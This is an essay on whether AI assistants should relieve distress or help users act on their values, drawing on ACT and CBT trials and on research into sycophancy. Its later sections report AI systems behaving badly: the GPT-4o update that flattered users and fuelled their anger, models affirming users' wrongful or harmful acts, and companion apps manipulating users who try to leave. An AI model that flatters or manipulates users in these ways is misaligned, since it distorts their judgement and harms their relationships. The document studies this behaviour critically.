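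Guilt differs from grief because the person can often do something about its cause. Suppose the brother writes to an assistant in the week of his wedding. He did humiliate his sister at the funeral, and he can't sleep because he keeps thinking about it. The assistant could tell him that everyone says things they regret when they are grieving. That would comfort him, but it might also make him less likely to ring her.

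*Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (University of Washington, 2022) describes eight experiments in which Andrew Hafenbrack and colleagues tested a similar effect with more than 1,400 people. In one, people wrote about either something they felt guilty about or an ordinary day, then listened to eight minutes of either guided breathing meditation or instructions to let their minds wander. Meditation lowered guilt after both kinds of writing. In two others, people recalled wronging someone and then divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday gift for that person, a charity and themselves. Those who had meditated gave about 17% less to the person they had wronged.

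The money was hypothetical, and the experiments don't show that meditation prevents real apologies. But an assistant could easily offer the brother a breathing exercise at one in the morning, and the exercise might weaken the feeling that would have led him to apologise. In the last experiment, people who did a loving-kindness meditation, in which they wished others well, reported stronger intentions to apologise and make up than people who had focused on their breathing.

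Anger at unfair treatment raises a different problem, because it can be justified and still harm the angry person. Suppose a warehouse worker writes that, for the third time, her supervisor has promoted a man she trained. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) says that a disappointed person wishes something had not happened, while an angry person sees it as a moral violation. She calls anger apt, or fitting, only if there was a real violation, the person knows about it and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion to it.

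The worker's anger could meet all these conditions and still keep her from getting the next promotion. Srinivasan grants that anger often makes things worse for people who suffer injustice, but she denies that this settles whether they should be angry. She gives the example of an unfaithful lover who says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". He commits a second wrong by treating the anger as a practical problem and ignoring what he did to deserve it. Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knows that a painting is beautiful, or that a situation is unjust, but feels nothing is missing something.

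A sceptic can reply that only people's actions matter, and Srinivasan's answer rests largely on intuition. But her conclusion is modest, since she accepts that victims may sometimes do best to give up their anger and insists only that this is a real sacrifice. She calls it an "affective injustice" when people have to choose between justified anger and improving their situation, a wrong on top of the original one.

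Relief can also make people less likely to act. *The Political Is Personal* tracked people's reactions to daily politics and found that those who managed their emotions by distracting themselves or rethinking the situation had greater wellbeing but less motivation to take political action. Experiments with 922 and 1,277 participants supported the main findings. An earlier summary of the research reported that people who accepted their emotions without trying to change them also felt better, without taking less political action. That is encouraging for ACT, although reacting to political news is different from dealing with a quarrel with a supervisor.

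Srinivasan also sees something troubling in telling people to nurse their anger, because it can turn them into instruments of a cause. The assistant could say that the promotion sounds unfair and help the worker decide whether to complain, look for another job or let it pass.

Panic without danger is the clearest case for soothing. Suppose a man wakes at three in the morning with his heart pounding, certain that something terrible is about to happen. He has had these attacks for years, his doctor has ruled out heart trouble, and he is safe at home. Since there is no danger, his fear gives him no reason to act. Asking what kind of man he wants to be would leave him in pain for no benefit. The assistant should help him slow his breathing and remind him that the last attack passed. Doing this every night could encourage experiential avoidance, so the assistant should also help him learn to manage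 the attacks, but it should still soothe him tonight. It has to be sure of the facts, because a man with chest pain and no such history needs urgent medical help.

Soothing would therefore help the man with panic attacks but fail the widower, the brother and the warehouse worker, so an assistant should not always do it or always avoid it.

CBT focuses on symptoms, but it also helps people judge whether a painful emotion fits their situation. Checking a frightening thought for accuracy, for example, is much the same as asking whether the fear fits. ACT therapists usually leave that question aside. So although people who want assistants to help users act on their values are more willing to leave fitting pain alone, ACT, the therapy they prefer, gives them less help in recognising it.

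### When a fitting emotion is too strong or lasts too long

People who think assistants should relieve distress can accept all of this and still think much distress is worth relieving, because an emotion can respond to something real and be far too strong or last far too long. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who cooks a meal for a friend, discovers that the friend lied about liking it, and is furious for the rest of her life.

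It is harder to say how much emotion is right. Clarke and Rawling argue in *True Blame* that a mild and a violent feeling of blame can represent an offence in the same way, although only one is proportionate to it. If so, accuracy alone can't explain why the violent feeling is excessive. An assistant has no formula for how long a widower should grieve, and it would be presumptuous to tell him that he had grieved long enough.

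But relief can be justified without any such judgement. Marušić says that he would have broken down if his intense grief had not eased. A woman whose child has died may have reason for more grief than she can bear, and she still has to sleep and collect her other child from school. These needs are excellent reasons to want less grief, even though they don't make her grief mistaken. Her grief can be fitting without her having a duty to feel it at full strength all day. An assistant can help her rest without suggesting that her loss was smaller than she thinks.

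This is a strong reply, and it applies to many of the people who write to assistants at night. But accepting it means giving up the idea that every drop in distress is an improvement. If the brother's guilt fades before he apologises to his sister, his anxiety score may fall, but he still owes her an apology.

### Acting on one's values while remaining miserable

The values aim has a corresponding problem. Suppose a father wants above all to be present for his children. With an assistant's help, he goes to their football matches and reads to them every night, but he has been depressed for two years and feels nothing while he does it. He is acting on his values, so the assistant has succeeded by the standard of the values aim.

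A hedonist would say that it has not helped him, unless he would have been even more miserable otherwise. On a desire theory, he has one of the things he most wants, but he presumably also wants to stop feeling like this. An objective list theorist could say that closeness to his children is good for him even though he can't enjoy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes hybrid theories, on which the goods on a list benefit people only if they enjoy or want them. If he has to enjoy his time with his children to benefit from it, he has much of what makes a good life but doesn't yet benefit from it.

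His children benefit, and he may be a better father than many happier men. But he can be good to others without his own life going well. Silverstein's objection to Nozick applies here too. If people can care about things that do them no good, helping them act on their values may not be enough to help them.

The assistant has probably helped the father with something important but left another serious problem untouched. His numbness doesn't fit anything in his life with his children, and he has reason to want it treated even if it never makes him miss a match. An assistant that aimed only to help users act on their values would therefore stop too soon. A woman who is sad while she cares for her dying mother is in a different position, because her sadness fits what is happening.

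### Soothing, persuading and manipulating

An assistant can change how someone feels by giving them reasons or by other means. Suppose a woman dreads being ignored, and the assistant points to an invitation from her brother. The invitation is evidence about whether her dread is warranted, and she can weigh it and remain unconvinced. This is persuasion, and any relief she feels depends on her own judgement.

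A breathing exercise, by contrast, would calm her just as well if her brother were planning to humiliate her, so it bypasses her judgement about him. That alone doesn't make it manipulative, or a warm bath would be manipulative too. She knows what the exercise is for and can decide whether to do it. Calming her this way doesn't imply anything about whether her dread is justified.

Soothing becomes manipulation when the assistant disguises it as a reason to believe something. If the assistant writes "I'm sure he didn't mean it" only to calm her, it is pretending to tell her something about her brother. A useful test is whether the reply would still calm her if the assistant explained why it chose it. A breathing exercise passes this test, because it can still help if the assistant says "This may calm you down, but you'll still have to decide what to do about Saturday." The reassurance about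 her brother fails, because the assistant would have to say "I have no idea what he meant, but you'll feel better if you think he was sorry."

True statements can also fail the test. An assistant that mentions the invitation but leaves out her brother's recent insult, which she described earlier in the conversation, is choosing evidence for its effect on her mood. It can also manipulate her by explaining her anger away. Srinivasan describes how bigots dismiss a woman's anger by calling her shrill, which treats the anger as a product of her character instead of a response to what someone did. Saying "You're just exhausted, things will look different tomorrow" is much kinder, but it can also dismiss her anger when she has a good reason for it.

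The test misses some cases. A warm tone may sway people even when they know about it, and an openly offered exercise can change a decision if it comes at the wrong moment. The brother might agree to the breathing meditation, fall asleep and never call his sister. No one would have deceived him, but his guilt would have faded before he had decided what to do about it. The assistant could first ask whether he wants to write to her, help with the message if he does, and then offer the exercise to help him sleep.

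## What trials of human therapy show about the two aims

Choosing between relief and valued action would matter less if both had the same results after a few months. Researchers have partly tested this by randomly assigning patients to either cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which mainly targets symptoms, or acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which mainly targets valued action. The therapies match the two aims only loosely, since CBT therapists also care how their patients live, and researchers often judge ACT by symptoms too.

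### ACT and CBT for anxiety disorders

Arch, Eifert and colleagues (2012), in *Randomized Clinical Trial of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT) Versus Acceptance and Commitment*, treated 128 adults in Los Angeles who had at least one anxiety disorder, most often panic disorder. They offered each patient 12 weekly sessions of either CBT or acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT). Both manuals gave the same number of sessions to exposure, in which patients deliberately face what they fear. CBT therapists presented exposure as a way to test frightening predictions and reduce anxiety over time. ACT therapists presented it as practice in doing something worthwhile while anxious.

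An outside expert who rated recordings found ACT methods in an average of 82% of the five-minute segments from ACT sessions, and in 4% of those from CBT sessions. The therapists were clearly delivering two different treatments.

| Mean score | Therapy | Before treatment | After treatment | 12 months after start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of main anxiety disorder (0–8, lower is better) | ACT | 5.70 | 3.11 | 2.33 |
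| | CBT | 5.55 | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| Quality of life (higher is better) | ACT | 0.19 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| | CBT | 0.55 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Psychological flexibility (higher is better) | ACT | 59.0 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| | CBT | 58.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 |

When treatment ended, the groups did not differ significantly on any outcome. The differences that appeared later point in opposite directions.

Among patients who completed treatment, those who received ACT had disorders that were about one point less severe at 12 months. The published effect size of 1.10 standard deviations makes this difference look larger than it was. Arch and colleagues divided it by the spread of scores before treatment, which was narrow because they had admitted only people who scored 4 or more. Dividing by the spread at 12 months gives 0.44, as they note in a footnote. They had severity ratings for only 54 patients at 12 months. More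 of the ACT group had been seeing another therapist at six months (39% against 19%), but excluding those patients did not change the pattern.

The researchers expected ACT patients to improve more on the quality-of-life questionnaire, which asks about values and satisfaction in 16 areas of life. Instead, CBT patients scored 0.42 standard deviations higher at 12 months. But they had scored higher at the start, which accounts for about half of the gap in the table, and the two groups' rates of improvement did not differ significantly. The result is poor evidence that CBT improves lives more than ACT. It does count against the claim that therapists have to aim at a valued life to help patients towards one. ACT patients did better on psychological flexibility, but the difference was clear only among those who completed treatment, and researchers designed that scale to measure what ACT teaches.

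Exposure may explain much of the similarity. A CBT therapist might encourage the woman with the wedding invitation to go and find out whether her brother really ignores her. An ACT therapist might encourage her to go because she wants to be there for him. Either way, she spends an hour in the church feeling sick and learns that she can tolerate it.

### Pooled results and a dispute about quality

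One trial of this size can easily miss a modest difference, so the pooled results matter more. *A meta-analysis of the efficacy of acceptance and commitment therapy* (A-Tjak et al., 2015) combined 39 trials with 1,821 patients who had mental or physical health problems. ACT beat the control conditions by 0.57 standard deviations on the trials' main outcomes and by 0.37 on life satisfaction and quality of life. It did not differ significantly from established treatments, chiefly CBT (p = 0.14).

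A year earlier, the psychologist Lars-Göran Öst had been more critical of ACT. *The efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* (Öst, 2014) pooled 60 trials with 4,234 participants and found an average effect size of 0.42, down from 0.68 in his 2008 review. He judged that the quality of ACT trials had not improved and that ACT was not yet well established for any disorder, though he rated it "probably efficacious" for chronic pain and tinnitus. The difference between ACT and cognitive or behavioural treatments was 0.16, which was not statistically significant.

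In *Departing from the Essential Features of a High Quality Systematic Review*, Atkins, Ciarrochi and colleagues (2017) replied that Öst's review contained 91 errors of fact or interpretation, affecting 80% of the trials. The team included Steven Hayes, who helped develop ACT. They asked each trial's lead author to look for mistakes in Öst's description of their work, then checked each complaint against the original paper. Most of the errors were unfavorable to ACT, which is not surprising, because researchers are quicker to notice mistakes that make their own work look bad.

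Atkins and colleagues' comparison of quality ratings is more persuasive. Öst and A-Tjak's team had scored 36 of the same trials on the same 22 criteria, and Öst's totals were about 10% lower. A-Tjak's two raters agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.93 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance), but the kappa between Öst and that team was only about 0.35. Atkins and colleagues could not check Öst's pooled effects because he did not give them the figures for each trial.

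This dispute has little bearing on the choice between the aims, because it concerns how well researchers have shown that ACT works at all. Both sides' reviews found no significant difference between ACT and CBT. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* (Hacker, Stone and MacBeth, 2016) also did not find ACT superior to established treatments for anxiety. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of acceptance- and mindfulness-based interventions* (Haller, Breilmann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies with a total of 1,815 adults with anxiety disorders and found that ACT's effects were comparable to those of CBT, though most of the studies gave too little information to judge their risk of bias. However, Atkins and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Ruiz in which ACT did better than CBT overall, including on depression and quality of life.

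Failing to find a difference between the therapies doesn't prove that they are equal. Detecting a true gap of 0.16 standard deviations with the usual 80% probability would take a trial of roughly 1,200 people, about nine times as many as Arch and colleagues treated. But a gap that small would be less than one point on the PHQ-9, if scores varied as much as they did among the students in the Kai chatbot trial. The evidence makes a large average difference unlikely, but a small one in either direction is still possible.

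The pattern may extend beyond ACT. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy (CBT) and Positive Psychotherapy (PPT)*, Engelhardt, Keller and colleagues (2026) compared online group CBT with positive psychotherapy, which focuses on building strengths and meaning, in 110 people with anxiety disorders. The groups differed overall on only one measure, a fear questionnaire, and not on happiness or quality of life.

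### Whether valued action comes before relief

Similar results after a year don't show how people improved. ACT therapists expect an anxious person to suffer less once she has started returning to what matters to her, while many people assume she has to feel better first.

*Increasing Valued Behaviors Precedes Reduction in Suffering* (Gloster, Klotsche and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 41 patients whose panic disorder or agoraphobia had not responded properly to earlier treatment. All received eight sessions of ACT over four weeks. At every session, they rated three things about the previous 24 hours from 0 to 10, online and without the therapist present: how upset they had been about their anxiety, how hard they had tried to make it go away, and how far they had acted in line with their values.

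The averages suggest the order that ACT predicts, with valued action increasing before suffering decreases. By the fourth session, valued action had risen from 4.88 to 6.02, about two-thirds of its eventual increase. Suffering had fallen from 5.41 to 4.97, only about a quarter of its eventual decrease, and its largest drop came between the fifth and sixth sessions.

Averages can hide what happens within each person, so Gloster and colleagues also modelled the change from one session to the next. In simplified form:

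change in suffering = a + b × (last suffering) + γ × (last valued action)

People who acted more on their values at one session tended to see a greater fall in suffering by the next, after allowing for how much they were already suffering. The researchers' estimates of this link were larger than those for any other link they tested. Suffering did not significantly predict later changes in valued action.

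These estimates are uncertain. The first was −2.12 with a standard error of 1.07, and the next two were not significantly different from zero, although the link was significant again in the second half of treatment. The model estimates a separate γ for each interval, which is hard to do precisely with 41 people and single-question measures.

Even firm evidence about which change came first would not prove that it caused the other. Trust in a therapist could cause both, leading a patient to go out more in the first week and worry less in the third. The therapists also discussed values from the first session, which gave their patients a reason to report valued action early. To test causation, researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to increase valued action and others not to. Gloster and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine causality and that they tested only one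 therapy. *Improvements in Depression and Mental Health After Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* provides even weaker evidence, since it reports that distress and depression fell as valued action increased but does not establish which came first.

The trial does support the more modest claim that people don't always need to feel better before they can act on their values. The patients still had panic after an average of 42 earlier therapy sessions, but as a group they began doing more of what mattered to them while they were still about as upset as before. This weakens the argument that an assistant has to calm people before it can help them with anything else, at least for people well enough to attend therapy twice a week.

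### Acting before feeling like it

Behavioural activation is a more direct test, because its therapists ask depressed people to act without waiting for their mood to improve. Depression makes people withdraw, which removes most of what might have lifted their mood. Suppose a man has not visited his allotment since the spring. He and his therapist would agree that he will spend 15 minutes there on Tuesday at ten, whatever his mood, and write down how he felt before and afterwards. If it goes well, they plan something longer, and if he doesn't go, they work out what got in the way and make the next step smaller.

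*A Component Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression* (Jacobson et al., 1996) tested which components of CBT patients needed. It randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to behavioral activation alone, activation plus work on negative thoughts, or the full therapy, which also addressed deeper beliefs. The therapists were experienced in the full therapy and expected it to do best. The full therapy did no better than activation alone, either at the end of treatment or six months later. Activation alone also changed negative thinking as much as the full therapy, which targeted it directly.

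That trial had about 50 patients per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The COBRA trial (Richards and colleagues, 2016) was larger, with 440 depressed adults in England, and tested whether activation was no worse than CBT. The researchers decided beforehand that activation would pass if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 1.9 points on the PHQ-9. A year after the trial began, both groups averaged 8.4, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 1.5. Junior mental health workers with no professional training in psychotherapy delivered the activation, while qualified psychotherapists delivered the CBT.

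Both trials show that therapists can leave out the direct work on thoughts without losing the benefit. They don't prove that activity itself lifts depression, because full CBT also includes activation, and patients in every group had a sympathetic person who expected to see them the following week.

An assistant that aimed only to relieve the man's depression would therefore have good reason to talk to him about the allotment and little reason to tell him to rest until he felt like going.

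### Chronic pain

The two aims are easier to tell apart when nobody can remove the symptom. Suppose a retired teacher has had back pain for nine years. Her doctors can find nothing to repair and have told her that moving is safe. When the pain flares, she cancels her plans and lies down, which helps for an hour or two. Over the years she has given up choir, gardening and visits to her grandson. If she judges each day by how much it hurt, cancelling seems sensible almost every time.

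ACT therapists would help her do more of what she values while she is still in pain. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for patients with chronic pain*, a meta-analysis, compared ACT with waiting lists, usual care and similar controls. ACT reduced pain interference, meaning how much pain gets in the way of daily life, by 0.50 standard deviations among 625 people, and functional impairment by 0.74 among 638. The teacher could improve on both measures by going back to choir, even if her back hurt as much as before.

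In *Exploring Changes in Valued Action in the Presence of Chronic Debilitating Pain* (Kemani, Olsson and colleagues, 2016), three adolescents receiving ACT rated their pain and their participation in valued activities every day. Their pain did not fall, so a researcher who had collected only the pain ratings would have called the treatment a failure, even if the adolescents had returned to activities they valued.

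CBT for people with chronic pain similarly tends to improve their mood without making the pain less intense. *A systematic review of cognitive behavioral therapy-based interventions for comorbid chronic pain* (Sanabria-Mazo, Colomer-Carbonell and colleagues, 2023) covered 13 trials with 1,661 participants who had both chronic pain and significant depression or anxiety. By the end of treatment, traditional CBT had reduced depression more than usual care in six of eight studies, and anxiety in five of six. The evidence also suggested that CBT improved quality of life, but overall it made no significant difference to pain intensity. Only one of the 13 trials tested ACT, so the review doesn't show which of the two therapies works better. According to *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy in Clinical Practice*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Veehof and colleagues found that acceptance-based and mindfulness-based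 treatments are good alternatives to CBT for chronic pain, but not superior to it.

The patients in these CBT trials did become less depressed and less anxious, and both are forms of distress, so chronic pain doesn't refute the distress aim. But anyone who adopts that aim has to say which distress they mean. Trying to relieve the teacher's pain could leave her lying down for another nine years, while seeing her grandson might relieve her despair.

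The same issue arises in other illnesses, though the evidence is thinner. According to *Efficacy of different psychological interventions for the treatment of inflammatory bowel disease*, no therapy consistently reduced the disease itself more than the others, but ACT looked most promising for anxiety, and mindfulness for depression and quality of life. In *Effects of acceptance and commitment therapy on psychological and health-related outcomes*, a meta-analysis of trials with stroke patients, ACT improved quality of life by 1.21 standard deviations. That estimate comes from only three trials and has a confidence interval of 0.03 to 2.39, so the true benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

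### Where the aims still disagree

If ACT and CBT reduce symptoms about equally, therapists can reduce symptoms without targeting them directly. The limited evidence about quality of life suggests that they can also improve people's lives without targeting values directly. So over several months, an assistant with either aim would often have reason to do much the same thing, which is to help the person face what she has been avoiding and get back to what she used to do.

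That conclusion does not extend to comfort in the moment, because none of these trials had a group whose therapists simply agreed that patients should stay home. The similar results therefore don't support the soothing reply to the wedding message.

The aims still conflict when avoidance keeps anxiety down. If the woman cuts off her brother, moves to another city and never attends another family occasion, her anxiety might fall and stay low for years because nothing sets it off. Her GAD-7 score would count as a success, even if she had wanted a relationship with him all along. One aim could also work much better than the other for some people without this showing in the trials' averages.

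The other remaining conflict arises when symptoms cannot be removed soon, or at all. Persistent pain is one example, and a widower's grief in the first months may be another. People who wait for relief from such symptoms could put off much of their lives.

### What does not carry over to assistants

Most of the therapists in the trial by Arch and colleagues were graduate students in their first or second year of treating patients. Their good results are less encouraging for software than they may seem, because the students had close support. Each had attended a three-day workshop with an expert in the therapy, and supervisors met them every week to review videos of their sessions, so a therapist who had pushed an anxious patient too hard could learn of it before the next appointment.

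The patients also had a course of treatment, so an uncomfortable session had time to lead to improvement. In the trial by Gloster and colleagues, average suffering fell by less than half a point by the third session. Someone who writes to an assistant once about a wedding gets less help than one session provides, and may stop reading if the first reply makes her feel worse. Even among the committed patients in the Los Angeles trial, about a third did not complete all 12 sessions.

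A therapist might not be essential. In *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the effectiveness of an acceptance and commitment*, adults with chronic pain who worked through an ACT self-help book with minimal support had less pain-related disability afterwards than people on a waiting list, by 0.57 standard deviations. El-Gabalawy, Sabourin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an Internet-Delivered Multidisciplinary Pain Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (IMPACT) Program*, tested a self-directed online course with people waiting for specialist pain care in Canada. Participants completed an average of 6.4 of the 10 modules. Among those who completed all or part of the course, pain interference had fallen by 0.92 standard deviations at the six-month follow-up, but there was no control group, and people who stick with a course may be those it suits. Both programmes were structured courses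 with exercises in a planned order, so an assistant that offered such a course would resemble them more closely than one that answers a single message.

The Los Angeles therapists phoned their patients once a month for six months after treatment to help with setbacks. The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal or severely depressed, and when one patient developed suicidal depression during the trial, they referred that person for more intensive care. A general assistant can't screen its users this way or phone them a month later.

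Patients had also sought help for an anxiety disorder, given informed consent and heard their therapist explain why the work would be uncomfortable. Even then, before the second session, those in ACT rated the rationale for their treatment less credible than those in CBT did, with averages of 4.92 and 6.08. A woman who asks an assistant at one in the morning for permission to stay home hasn't agreed to any of this. Before trying to help her go to the wedding while she still feels sick, the assistant should explain why going might help and ask whether she wants to try.

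## How training for approval turns support into flattery

The woman rates the reply before she knows how Saturday went, so an assistant that asks her to consider going to the wedding risks a worse rating than one that tells her she can stay home. Training on many such ratings favours quick relief, even if no rater wants flattery.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer could score relief and benefit from 0 to 10. Reply A tells the woman that she owes her brother nothing, and it scores 8 for relief that night and 2 for benefit a week later. Reply B helps her work out what she wants to do about him, and it scores 5 for relief and 7 for later benefit. If the developer trains the assistant only on relief that night, the training favors Reply A, 8 to 5.

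Now give the later benefit a weight of w and the immediate relief a weight of 1 − w:

score of A = 8(1 − w) + 2w = 8 − 6w

score of B = 5(1 − w) + 7w = 5 + 2w

B wins when 5 + 2w is greater than 8 − 6w, so w must exceed 0.375. The developer can therefore care more about how she feels tonight than about next week and still get the better reply.

In practice the weight would have to be higher, because later benefit is hard to measure. Few people will answer a questionnaire a week after a conversation, and a cautious prediction based on those few answers will understate the difference between the replies. If the predictions fell halfway between the true values and their average, they would be 3.25 for A and 5.75 for B, and w would have to exceed about 0.55, so weighting tonight and next week equally would favour A.

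### How much raters prefer agreement

The example assumes that people rate the soothing reply higher. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked how strong this preference is in three collections of human ratings, using a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was a little smaller in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies, and almost disappeared in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

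Much of this preference is reasonable, since the gap was often largest when the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly towards the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore weaken the pressure to flatter by changing whom they ask and how. Votes like those in Chatbot Arena would be a poor basis for training an assistant to give advice on family quarrels.

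### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

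Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example, this would be like lowering w, although OpenAI has not said that its main signal measured later benefit.

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. The new version complimented people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

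Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. User approval had therefore misled the company both as a training signal and as evidence that the training had worked.

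OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users like the model. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's account is credible partly because it embarrasses the company. But neither post describes a test that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

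### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested how often models flatter people and how that flattery affects them. The researchers gave 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Reddit users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

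The headline figure is probably a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the researchers' chart shows an average gap of 48 between the models and that rate. The models would then have endorsed the action about 87% of the time. However, this rate counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, and the typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies.

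Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. One of the two also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approval, compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

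| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

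Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how much they wanted to make amends. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Many participants still described the flattering AI as objective or fair.

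Warning people that an AI is sycophantic may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which recruited 2,800 people and showed some of them a banner above the chat saying that the AI was sycophantic. As the title indicates, the banner changed how they saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

If the woman's brother asked such an assistant about the funeral, he might come away surer that he had done nothing wrong and less willing to ring her. The live chats are the best guide to the size of the effect on willingness, which was half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured what people intended to do and did not check who later apologised.

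### Criticism of the experiments

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that highly rated online comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to how people respond to one another in ordinary life, where friends also flatter each other. According to Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng also warned that less flattery could make an assistant seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human standard fits, because people use one assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They had chosen third parties with no stake in the quarrel as their standard because users often take AI to be neutral. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results.

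Their reply is persuasive about how often models flatter. A more serious limitation, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Disapproval may have made people humbler, in which case the table overstates the harm from flattery. By the time *Science* published the letter and reply together in July 2026, two newer papers, one co-authored by Cheng and Lee, had added the missing comparisons.

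*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that disapproval accounted for some of the earlier effect, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

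Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared AI advice with no AI. They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks, picked at random from 30 in economics and social science, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. For each task, they asked which way the person was leaning. Their standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, but talking to it still moved choices away from initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Only about one in ten of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted an effect that large in that direction. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the shift away from initial leanings but did not leave people more polarised than those who had no chat.

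A biased adviser can still mention something the person had not considered, so a flattering conversation may not always leave people worse off than no conversation. But people deciding how to invest have less pride to protect than people who have wronged a relative, and the benefit shrank as flattery increased. On this evidence, an assistant that takes the woman's side will probably leave her less willing to make up with her brother than one that challenges her, but perhaps no less willing than if she had asked nobody.

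### Approval, time spent and return visits

A company can train its model to earn approval for each reply, to keep people talking longer, or to bring them back and keep them subscribed. Critics of AI companies often say that flattery is "good for engagement", which treats these three goals as one. But the woman might approve of the soothing reply, close the app after two minutes and never return. Or she might spend an hour arguing with an assistant that annoys her.

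Users seem to penalise candour more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions with it or get its feedback on emails. In a separate test, simulated users pressed the model to change its answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. Yet the human participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and they liked the flattering versions no better than the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that extra flattery made people enjoy their chatbot less and find it less useful.

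Companies may therefore gain little by making assistants more flattering, but they could lose approval by making them franker. *Who's in Charge?* also found that users gave higher approval to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another version to say it gave the most useful advice.

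Companion apps show how a product can hold people's attention without pleasing them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then announced that it was leaving, 200 times per app. Five of the apps tried to manipulate the user into staying in an average of 37.4% of cases:

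| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

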